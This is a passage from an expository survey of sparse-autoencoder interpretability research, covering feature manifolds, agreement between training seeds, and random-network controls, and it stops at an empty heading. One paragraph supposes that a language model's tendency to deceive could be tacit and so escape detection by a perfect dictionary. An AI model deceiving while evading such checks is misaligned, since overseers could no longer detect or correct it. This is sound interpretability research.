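A network may not have a complete list of features for any dictionary to find. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes two assumptions behind the hope that such a list exists. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that all or nearly all the variables a network uses are directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough dictionary of latents would describe the network completely. Smith, who wrote the post while working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that many variables are directions but doubts both assumptions.

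The second assumption is hard even to state, because it isn't clear what a simple concept is. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and we have no rule for whether a network should have one direction for dogs or one for each breed. Some directions might have a clear function but no meaning outside the network, like the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who read only the texts that activate a latent for such a direction would probably never work out what it did.

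Smith also uses the coloured shapes to argue that a longer catalogue can give less understanding. Someone who memorises nine combinations has missed that colour and shape are separate. This is persuasive if the network keeps them separate, but a network may need to represent them together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, ask whether a network's representations have more structure than a "bag of features", a list with no record of how its members are related. A red square next to a blue circle and a blue square next to a red circle both give the list "red, blue, square, circle". A network that has to tell these scenes apart needs more than this list, and one solution would be a variable for "blue square". A latent for a combination could then be correct, and splitting it into parts would lose information that the network uses.

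Smith's most radical objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched many continuations and that move did better on average. It acts on the knowledge that the move is stronger, but it may have no internal variable that holds the reason. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. If a language model's tendency to deceive were tacit, even a perfect dictionary would contain no latent for deception, and a researcher who checked every latent would wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

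AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search inside a language model. The example therefore shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. It still weakens an argument researchers sometimes make, that a model must have many undiscovered features because it can state facts for which they have found no latent. This argument holds only if the model needs a separate direction for everything it knows. Smith concludes that SAEs are better suited to finding examples of worrying representations than to guaranteeing that there are none.

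### Curved features

A network may also represent something explicitly, but as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Researchers call these feature manifolds, and the circle of weekdays from the first section is one. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. Whether the SAE had 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered an arc, and together they tiled the circle.

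A simplified calculation shows why more tiles help. Suppose n latents point at evenly spaced places on a circle of radius one, and only the nearest is active for each point. The average squared error is then

½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

This is 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.05 for 8 and 0.006 for 24. Each increase in the number of latents improves the score, and each latent would probably look meaningful, since it responds to a narrow range of neighbouring points. But the circle has no natural divisions, so the number of pieces depends only on how many latents are available to represent it.

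Tiles can pass a test of persistence that compares directions. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around the circle, every direction in the plane is within 7.5 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.99. All 8 latents of a smaller dictionary would therefore have a match in the larger one, although there are no atoms to find. Comparing when the latents are active is more informative. A latent that is active on an eighth of the circle and one that is active on a third of that arc have a correlation of only about 0.55, if we count each as on or off. So the 60% and 66% that Peng and colleagues obtained by comparing activity are better evidence for atoms than the larger figures they obtained by comparing directions.

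Tiling could also use up latents that might have found other features. An ordinary feature needs one latent, but each latent added to a common curved feature can reduce error a little more, and that reduction may be larger than the one from finding a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was curved. When the error on that feature fell slowly enough with each added latent, the SAE found only 3 million features, because the other latents had gone to the curved one. The error of such an SAE would keep falling as it grew, even though it found few new features.

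It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. In a variant where the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping the SAEs, which did not tile. If features in real networks vary in strength like this, curved features may do little harm.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the outcome also depends on sparsity. They built artificial activations from known curved features and checked whether a small group of latents could reconstruct each feature. This worked best with about four active latents per input. With too many, redundant latents were active at each point and became less specific. Even then, they could recover the feature's shape by analysing latents together. An SAE can therefore preserve a curved feature, but a researcher who labels latents one at a time won't see it, and the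 dictionary doesn't mark which latents belong together.

Peng and colleagues argue that curves are compatible with atoms. They took the embeddings of all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31", which form a ring, and found that twelve latents for months were enough to reproduce it. On their account, the ring arises because neighbouring months tend to be active together. But the result would look the same if the network treated the ring as one continuous quantity and each latent covered a section of it. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could move an activation a little way around the ring and see whether later layers respond to a new date or to a change in the strength of two months. An embedding model has no later layers, so this experiment would need a language model.

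## Repeating the extraction with other seeds and other encoder designs

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights is a simpler check than changing the dictionary's size. A number called the seed sets those weights. If two runs share their design, data and settings but not their seed, any difference between their dictionaries comes from the starting weights, not from the network under study. Such differences would be a reason to doubt that extracting features with an SAE counts as observing the network's internals.

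### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,302 in another. To compare runs, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then pair the latents. The simplest rule is to match each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but several latents can then have the same match. A stricter rule is to use the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

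Pairing the two most similar latents first can lower the total similarity across all pairs. Suppose latent a has a similarity of 0.9 with c and 0.8 with d, while latent b has 0.8 with c and 0.1 with d. Pairing a with c leaves b with d, for a total of 1.0. Pairing a with d and b with c gives 1.6. A dictionary of thousands of latents has far too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, finds the one with the highest total efficiently.

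Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this algorithm twice for each pair of SAEs, once on the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both runs matched it to the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

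Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Longer training increased agreement between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was labelled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and a language model using this label scored 0.865 out of 1 at distinguishing passages that activated the latent from passages that didn't. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Shared latents were easier to label on average, but a good label doesn't show that a latent would appear with another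 seed. Someone who trains a single SAE will probably also miss some latents that another seed would have found.

### How far agreement can rise

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a main goal when they design SAEs, and that the pessimism is premature. They measure it by the average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing:

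PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

where n is the number of latents and a′ᵢ is the partner of aᵢ in the other run. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80. This doesn't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because an average cosine of 0.80 is not the same as 80% of latents being shared. Song and colleagues had also tried several settings for each design and kept those with the highest consistency.

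Similarity depended strongly on how common a latent was. The rarest latents had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common had 0.96. Partners with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the two partners' labels were on a scale from 1 to 10, and pairs in the highest range of cosines averaged 8.3, while pairs in the lowest averaged 1.7.

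Song and colleagues used synthetic data, where the true features are known, to compare how consistent SAEs are across runs with how well they recover those features. TopK SAEs with as many latents as features scored about 0.97 on both. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 features, its best 80 latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra latents approximated features that other latents already covered, and these approximations differed between runs. Two runs can therefore differ in many latents even though each has found nearly all the true features.

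They also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement, a uniqueness theorem with conditions much like those for recovering known features. It applies to SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly, and it assumes a set of k·C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. One of their tests had 16 features with three active at a time, so the theorem would require 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. They used 50,000 and still got a consistency of 0.97, so in this easy case training needed far fewer examples than the theorem assumes. With thousands of latents the required number is enormous, and the theorem doesn't cover real SAEs in any case, because they don't reconstruct the data perfectly.

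The amount of training data affects agreement between SAEs more than it affects the usual scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction not far from the reference's, but only 2% of the latents met the strict criterion for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, so runs with different seeds might agree even less.

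Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the small-sample and full-sample dictionaries become identical as the data grow, if four conditions hold. The runs must have the same objective, and the samples must represent the same data. Training must also come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents, neither of which is guaranteed for a real SAE.

### Latents that return and latents that don't

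A comparison of two runs can't show whether an unmatched latent rarely appears or just happened to be missing from the other run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Training on more data reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

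Stable and unstable latents respond to different things. Typical labels for unstable latents were 'the substring "wr" at the start of words' and 'words ending in the substring "-el"'. Stable latents had labels such as 'the phrase "no longer"' or "reflexive pronouns". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its label alone 88% of the time.

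To find out which latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of them to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction. They also put the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers more than made up for the difference by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm than removing the unstable ones, which did little.

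This is reassuring for anyone who wants a broad description of what the layer carries, but less so for someone looking for a rare, important variable. Rare features contribute little to the squared error, so such a variable could easily be among the latents that appear in some runs and not in others.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the sparsity rule. The table shows some of the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on the same layer.

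| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most repeatable dictionary and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more repeatable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song and colleagues had tuned each design separately, and their L1 dictionaries contained many latents that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average repeatability. The ranking probably depends on such choices.

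The two-neuron example from the first section suggests one reason why a penalty could help. The TopK loss was the same for both dictionaries, so which one training found would depend on the seed, whereas the L1 penalty was nearly always lower for one of them.

To build a stable SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. During this extra training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

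### A fixed plane with movable axes

An unstable latent might be an accident of one run, or one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run captures. The same two-neuron example shows how the second can happen. Dictionary A held three directions 120 degrees apart, and dictionary B held their pairwise sums, which are the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. Suppose now that the activations all have length one and are spread evenly around the plane. Any turned copy of A can rebuild each of them exactly from the two latents on either side of it. If the activation lies at an angle φ from one of these latents, their two values add up to

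2 cos(60° − φ)

which is 1 if the activation points along a latent and 2 if it lies halfway between two. The average over all angles is about 1.65. Turning the dictionary changes which activations lie close to a latent, but not how many do, so the penalty averages 1.65λ however far we turn it. The loss has no preference, and the seed decides.

Every run would then find the same plane, but the data would not favor any run's axes. If two runs differ by a rotation of 60 degrees, each latent's nearest counterpart has a cosine of 0.5, and by the usual threshold none of the latents reappeared. If they differ by 30 degrees, the cosine is 0.87 and all of the latents count as reappearing, even though the data determine their directions no better than in the first case.

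Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they occupy) of about 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for the stable latents. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also accounted well for the unstable group in another. Some overlap is unavoidable with spaces this large, since a random direction has, on average, 65% of its squared length within any subspace with 65% of the dimensions.

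In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run, and it worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that it flags, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable. The region where latents are unstable is therefore much the same from run to run, although it has hundreds of dimensions rather than two.

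They then built a synthetic case in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true features closely. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the directions that different runs found for them lay in similar subspaces.

In this case the plane did contain true features, but the SAEs failed to find them. The researchers partly recovered them by taking activations on which only one unstable latent was active and subtracting what the stable latents contributed. Each remainder should be close to one of the 20 features, and grouping the remainders gave directions much nearer to the true ones. The method relied on knowing that there were 20 features. But it shows that the activations contained more information about the features' directions than the SAEs extracted, so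 an unstable latent in GPT-2 is not evidence that the network has no definite features in that region. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic case does not prove that all instability in real models arises this way.

### Crowded latents

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbours tended to be more repeatable. They had expected the opposite, as one might if the account above is right, because a crowded region offers more ways to choose the axes. They trained TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia 70M with three seeds and measured each latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Using how often each latent was active to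 pick the stable one was right only 61% of the time.

Crowding alone could produce these matches. In a crowded region, another run is likely to have some direction within the threshold, whether or not it is the same latent, as with the 30-degree turn above. Lim and colleagues ruled this out by comparing when the latents were active. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-closest latent in the other run had a correlation of almost zero.

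Lim and colleagues count this as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation. It is evidence against the idea that stable latents are arbitrary members of a subspace, but Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the explanation for latents that don't reappear, and the correlations cover only those that do. Both could be right if networks have some dense groups of related features that every run separates in the same way, and other regions that different runs separate differently. Lim and colleagues did not test whether matched latents also have the same effect on the network's output.

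### The same dictionary with different active latents

Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still disagree about which of them are present in a given activation. For example, a dictionary in the plane might contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals twice the first direction plus once the second, but it also equals once the first plus 1.41 times the diagonal. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so two SAEs with this dictionary could disagree about whether the latent for (0, 1) is active.

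In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that dictionaries exist for which two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with the same directions and still activate different latents. They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and nearly the same active latents, up to order and sign. Identifiability doesn't establish whether the latents are true features, but if two runs give incompatible answers, at least one describes the model incorrectly.

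They propose three changes to TopK. The first allows latents to take negative values, so that a dictionary doesn't need separate latents for a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes latents towards right angles if they are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that corrects its output over five steps. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. "Directions" is the average cosine between matched latents, and "active sets" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

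| Design | Directions, synthetic | Active sets, synthetic | Directions, Pythia 160M | Active sets, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A value of 0.40 means that two ordinary TopK SAEs, each with 40 active latents, share only about 23 of them on a typical token. Allowing negative values raises this to about 31. Whether a given latent is active on a given vector therefore depends on the seed more often than you would expect from the agreement between directions.

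The near-perfect synthetic result did not carry over to a real model. Part of the reason may be that the synthetic features took negative values, which an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent with one latent. On Pythia, the five-step encoder reconstructed best but was the least repeatable. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low repeatability to the difficulty of training it. Their theorem also requires a low reconstruction error on essentially every input, which real SAEs don't achieve.

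### What each encoder can pick out

Runs with different seeds still use the same encoder design, which limits the sets of activations a latent can respond to. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. If three concepts correspond to low, medium and high values along one direction, a latent can respond to everything above a threshold or, with a negative weight, everything below it, but it can't respond to the medium values alone.

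*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumption behind each design. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can give a concept its own latent only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete, so the regions where they activate have more flexible shapes, but concepts must differ in angle. Because TopK always uses the same number of latents, it also assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

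They tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, and no more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't. A latent scores 0.5 if, for example, it is active on three equally common concepts and its label names only one of them. In another test, five concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a concept's variance only when it could use more latents than the concept had dimensions, whereas the other designs used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

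Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, without these two restrictions. Each latent has a reference point, and the latents whose points are nearest the activation become active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains that a standard SAE captures a curved concept with a group of directions whose combinations contain the curve, while an SAE like SpaDE places landmarks along it. SpaDE had an F1 score of 1 for both clusters. On activations from a vision model, its best latents picked out some image classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

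SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts lie at a distance from each other. The tests suited it because Hindupur and colleagues looked only at concepts that never occur together, and superposition matters mainly when several features are present at once. The results therefore don't show that SpaDE is better for a language model, but they do show that a whole family of SAEs can miss a concept for the same reason, and that retraining them with new seeds would not reveal the omission.

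### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between extraction runs is weaker evidence when the runs are not independent, and researchers can overlook what their runs have in common. One study matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which may partly explain the matches. In their own experiments, and in those of Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues, all runs used the same data in the same order, which probably makes the runs more alike.

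The influence of a shared objective is harder to remove. When the L1 penalty favours the pairwise sums in the two-neuron example, a hundred runs with different seeds that all reach the best solution will find the same three directions that the network doesn't use. The L1 SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' table may be highly repeatable partly because the penalty produces the same compromise each time.

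Suppose that a latent that matches a model feature reappears in a new run with probability 0.95, and that an accidental latent reappears with probability 0.05. Each reappearance then multiplies the odds that the latent is genuine rather than accidental by 0.95/0.05 = 19. But if the objective itself produces a wrong latent, that latent also reappears with probability 0.95. Reappearance then doesn't change the odds that the latent is genuine rather than a product of the objective, whether there are two runs or 96. New seeds can therefore help identify accidents of training, but they can't reveal faults that the method repeats in every run. Hacking's light and electron microscopes could help detect such faults because they depended on different physics.

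A dictionary that no other run reproduces can still contain latents that carry real information. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on small networks that solve equations from physics, so they knew which quantities a solution involves. Matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1 to 2% exceeded 0.7. Yet in the SAEs they examined, single latents closely followed quantities such as the position of a moving wave, with correlations of up to 0.95. That figure overstates the match, because these were the best of 512 latents and smooth quantities correlate easily.

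Changing an SAE's encoder gives a somewhat more independent check than changing its seed. If TopK, JumpReLU and SpaDE all found the same latent, a fault in just one of the encoders could not explain it. But all three minimise squared error on the same activations and rebuild them by adding up directions, so a bias towards common features would affect them all.

The best independent check in these studies is still the effect on the network's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from GPT-2, its predictions got worse, which is evidence that these latents, as a group, carry something the network uses. It doesn't establish that each latent is a separate variable, because removing a plane the network uses does the same damage whichever axes the SAE assigns to it.

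## Untrained models and random dictionaries as blank controls

A latent that returns with every seed may still come from the text or the training objective rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can check this with a blank control, such as a network that has learned nothing. In a well-known example from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

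*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and found activations that correlated with whether the sentence was positive. The correlations disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance in a trained network but no larger than in a random one, because a correction for chance doesn't remove them.

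### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in SAEs, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights or embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

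| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained token vectors |
| Initial | Took the model's weights from before training |
| Noise | Kept the trained weights but gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred |

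They trained TopK SAEs on each version, with 32 active latents per token, and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write labels for 100 random latents from each SAE. They scored the labels with a test called fuzzing, in which Llama receives passages with some tokens marked and judges from the label whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

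For the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction quality didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either, though it was often far worse for the noise version. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text, or changing the dictionary size within the usual range, made little difference. Heap and colleagues could not compare how much reconstruction damages the model's predictions, because a random network already predicts text very badly.

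The smallest models were a partial exception. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model had relatively low scores, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that auto-interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. A method that passes this control on a small model can therefore fail it on a large one.

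The label score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. On the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a very small dictionary with only four active latents per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard one, yet its labels scored about as well. The score seems to measure how easy the latents are to describe, which is weak evidence of how well the dictionary as a whole describes the network.

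### Single tokens and wider concepts

Some latents from random networks detect a token regardless of its meaning. One, from layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model, was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". This is possible because the network's weights, though random, stay the same. Each time "Stark" occurs, the network starts from the same vector and applies the same arithmetic, so the resulting activations are similar. In the noise version, the token has no vector of its own, so there is nothing consistent for an SAE to find.

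Heap and colleagues measured how closely latents were tied to particular tokens. For the passages that activate a latent most strongly, let p_t be the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

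In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It tended to be lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone isn't enough to show abstraction, since the noise version had consistently high entropy and Llama couldn't describe what its latents responded to. The most informative comparison looked at both entropy and label accuracy for individual latents in the largest model. In the random versions, labels became less accurate as latents responded to more tokens. Only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

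Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a rough measure of abstraction. A latent that was active on "bank" only when the word meant the side of a river would have an entropy of zero, although the network would need context to identify that meaning. Trained networks also have plenty of simple latents, such as one from the first layer of the trained model that responds to "Security".

The control therefore weakens some SAE results more than others. A good average label score is no longer much evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. But the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and it is hard to see how a random network could give such different inputs a common direction.

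### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests showed that SAEs can miss most of the true features, also devised a control for real models. They kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They did this in three ways:

- *Frozen decoder.* Each latent's direction keeps its random starting value. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
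- *Frozen encoder.* The weights that determine which activations a latent responds to stay random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance, the researchers used three common tests. The auto-interpretability score was the share of 100 passages that GPT-4o mini classified correctly from a latent's label. For sparse probing, they selected the latent whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a property such as positive sentiment, and measured how well it classified new texts. For causal editing, they took the latents active on a word such as "Paris" and replaced some of their values with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

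The frozen versions' main scores were very close to those of a fully trained SAE: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

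However, the headline figures come from different frozen versions. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on the twelfth layer of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

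The frozen decoder almost matches full training on probing but not on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The researchers made 30 comparisons on each test, across two types of SAE and several layers and models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Because each comparison used only three training runs, real differences may have gone undetected in some of the others.

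The editing score also has a high baseline. It averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result. In layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51. The frozen versions come close to it there mainly because none of the SAEs edits the model well.

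### How random the soft-frozen directions are

Only the soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing, so its value as a control depends on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, any given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted distance of at least one starting direction. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently, without finding the model's features.

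But a cosine of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. If r is a latent's random starting direction, its final direction can be

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length one at right angles to r. Suppose the network uses a feature f. A random r will be almost at right angles to f, so training can set u very close to f, and d then has a cosine of about 0.6 with f. If all the directions had stayed random, the best of 73,728 would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can't match a feature closely, but it can contain a substantial learned component.

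The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter limits, so we can check how much this component matters. The table's middle column shows the largest possible size of u's contribution.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Room for a learned component | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.56 |

The editing score falls slowly at first, then drops sharply when the directions can't move at all. This suggests that the learned components account for much of the score, even when they are small. The sparse probing score stays between 0.64 and 0.67 at every limit.

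The interpretability result has a similar weakness when used as a control. A label describes the texts on which a latent is active. The encoder determines those texts, and both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder. Their high scores show that the label test doesn't depend on a latent's direction, but they don't show that random latents are easy to interpret. The frozen encoder is the better control for labels. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would score 0.5, so training made a clear difference.

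Sparse probing results change least when parts of the SAE are random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any property. The dead salmon study also searched so many candidates that some matched by chance, but here the researchers check the chosen latent on new texts. The correlation is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the SAE learned to isolate the property.

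Their experiments also suggest that ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starting points for some time. After 5% of training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. If many directions never move far, that could help explain why SAEs with different seeds end up with different dictionaries.

### Artefacts of the method or structure in the text

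The results on random networks have three possible interpretations. The latents could be artefacts that the SAE produces regardless of its input, just as aligning pure noise produced a portrait of Einstein. They could describe the text, which affects the activations of any network, trained or not. Or the tests could be too weak to detect a real difference between trained and random networks.

The noise version is evidence against the first interpretation, at least as a general account. Labels became nearly useless when tokens no longer had stable vectors, even though the SAE, the training procedure and the labelling method were the same. The SAE's results for "Stark" in a random network therefore reflect that network's activations.

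A short calculation also shows why a random network should preserve structure. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions from a list, with strengths s, which we can write as x = Ds, where the columns of D are the directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)s

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but not their strengths, so just as few strengths are above zero. If the input was suitable for an SAE, the output usually will be too. Heap and colleagues argue that an SAE might then be correctly interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs.

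Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add structure. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 512 features in 256 dimensions and, for comparison, with random noise. Before the inputs passed through a small random network, SAEs could describe the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, which suggests that the random network itself produces activations that are easy to describe sparsely. Some of the apparent features of a random language model could therefore come from its architecture rather than from the text, but the researchers leave open how much.

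### Features of the data and features of the model

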